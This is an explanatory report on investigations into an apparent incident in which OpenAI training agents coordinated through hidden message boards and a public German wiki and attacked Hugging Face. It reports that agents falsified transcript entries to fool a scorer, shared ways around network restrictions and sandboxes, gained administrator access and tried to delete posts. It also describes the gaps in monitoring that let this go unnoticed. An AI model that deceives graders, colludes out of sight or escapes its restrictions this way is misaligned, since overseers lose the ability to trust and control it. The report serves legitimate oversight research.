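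At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but its search missed some known cases, and it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. According to METR, the technique did not let agents see anything that was missing from their transcripts. It could therefore disguise what an agent did more easily than what it had read.

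OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains the difference.

The copy of the board is a second record of what agents posted, similar to the independent records that Dai and colleagues tested. If a transcript were falsified to hide a post, the post would still be on the board. The board may not be perfectly reliable, because agents had gained administrator access to the service before OpenAI made the copy. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no case in which they succeeded.

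The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

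GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A person can check a match between a post and the action that created it by comparing the two texts. Conclusions about an agent's motive for joining the attack, or about how much a message changed its behaviour, depend on the analyst's judgement. The coverage estimate falls between these two cases. It would be too low if the AI failed to find a writer and too high if it named the wrong one.

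### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had far more access than any outside investigator, but it was slow to recognise the network of communication among its agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving each other notes in the package service on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using this first message board. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run that was also using the service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

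When the service failed in early July, the leaders who handled the incident did not know about the board or did not understand its importance. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, and agents in the next run created a new one. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

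According to the technical report, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others. An overseer who suspected hidden communication could have narrowed the search by starting with the agents working on unsolved tasks.

OpenAI also reviewed the agents' reasoning during one of the training runs behind the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. It says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, a claim METR did not assess. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent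 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not disclose the specific prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge whether its wording encouraged the agents to collaborate.

### The wiki case

In September 2026, outside researchers used only public evidence to describe another group of agents. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts, most of them on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. The agents had to answer timed questions by looking things up online, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Most of the activity took place in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers think these agents were a different group from those involved in the attack, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated.

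The researchers used the wiki's edit history to recover the text, order and poster's self-chosen name for most posts, including many that a moderator had deleted. The wiki did not keep the shortest edits, so some deleted pages are lost. The researchers had no transcripts and could not see the agents' reasoning.

Investigators had to infer whose agents these were. TechSpot lists the evidence as OpenAI-style names, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, page requests associated with ChatGPT and visits from addresses that OpenAI owns, and notes that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of the agents' edits on the wiki came from Azure. Many other companies also use Azure, so that figure is weak evidence of a link to OpenAI without the other clues.

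The number of agents on the wiki is also unknown. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 distinct names, or about five posts per name. The July board had roughly 60 messages and files per agent. The wiki agents may have had shorter runs, or some may have used several names. Unlike METR, the wiki researchers could not use transcripts to check whether a name belonged to one agent.

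Some links between agents are clear. On 20 June an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another said it had used the method successfully. The second agent's reference to the method is much stronger evidence of communication than the timing alone. Matching answers are weaker evidence because two agents could have looked up the same fact. An agent that copied an answer and posted nothing would leave no link that the researchers could attribute to a named agent.

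The wiki researchers also could not estimate how much they had missed. METR could sample messages and look for their writers in a nearly complete set of transcripts, but the wiki researchers had no list of agents or sites to check against. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached twelve more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones.

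### What each level of access allowed

| Evidence | What investigators could establish | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts (wiki researchers) | Names, order of posts, explicit replies | Number of agents, silent readers, motives |
| Full board and about 285 transcripts (METR's second visit) | Nearly all posts and the main types of message | Most writers and readers, extent of coordination |
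| Full board and about 1,300 transcripts (METR's third visit) | Nearly all writers, many readers, stated reasons for acting | Other channels, effect of any single message |

Measuring a message's effect would have required removing it and rerunning the agents that read it. The investigators could not do this with the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR reports no such test with that model. METR's claims about influence are therefore based on the order of events and on what agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not include everything that affected them.

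The wiki researchers had the weakest evidence, but it is the easiest to check. They published their data with personal information removed, so anyone can test a proposed link between two wiki agents against the original posts. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so readers of METR's report mostly have to trust its reconstruction.
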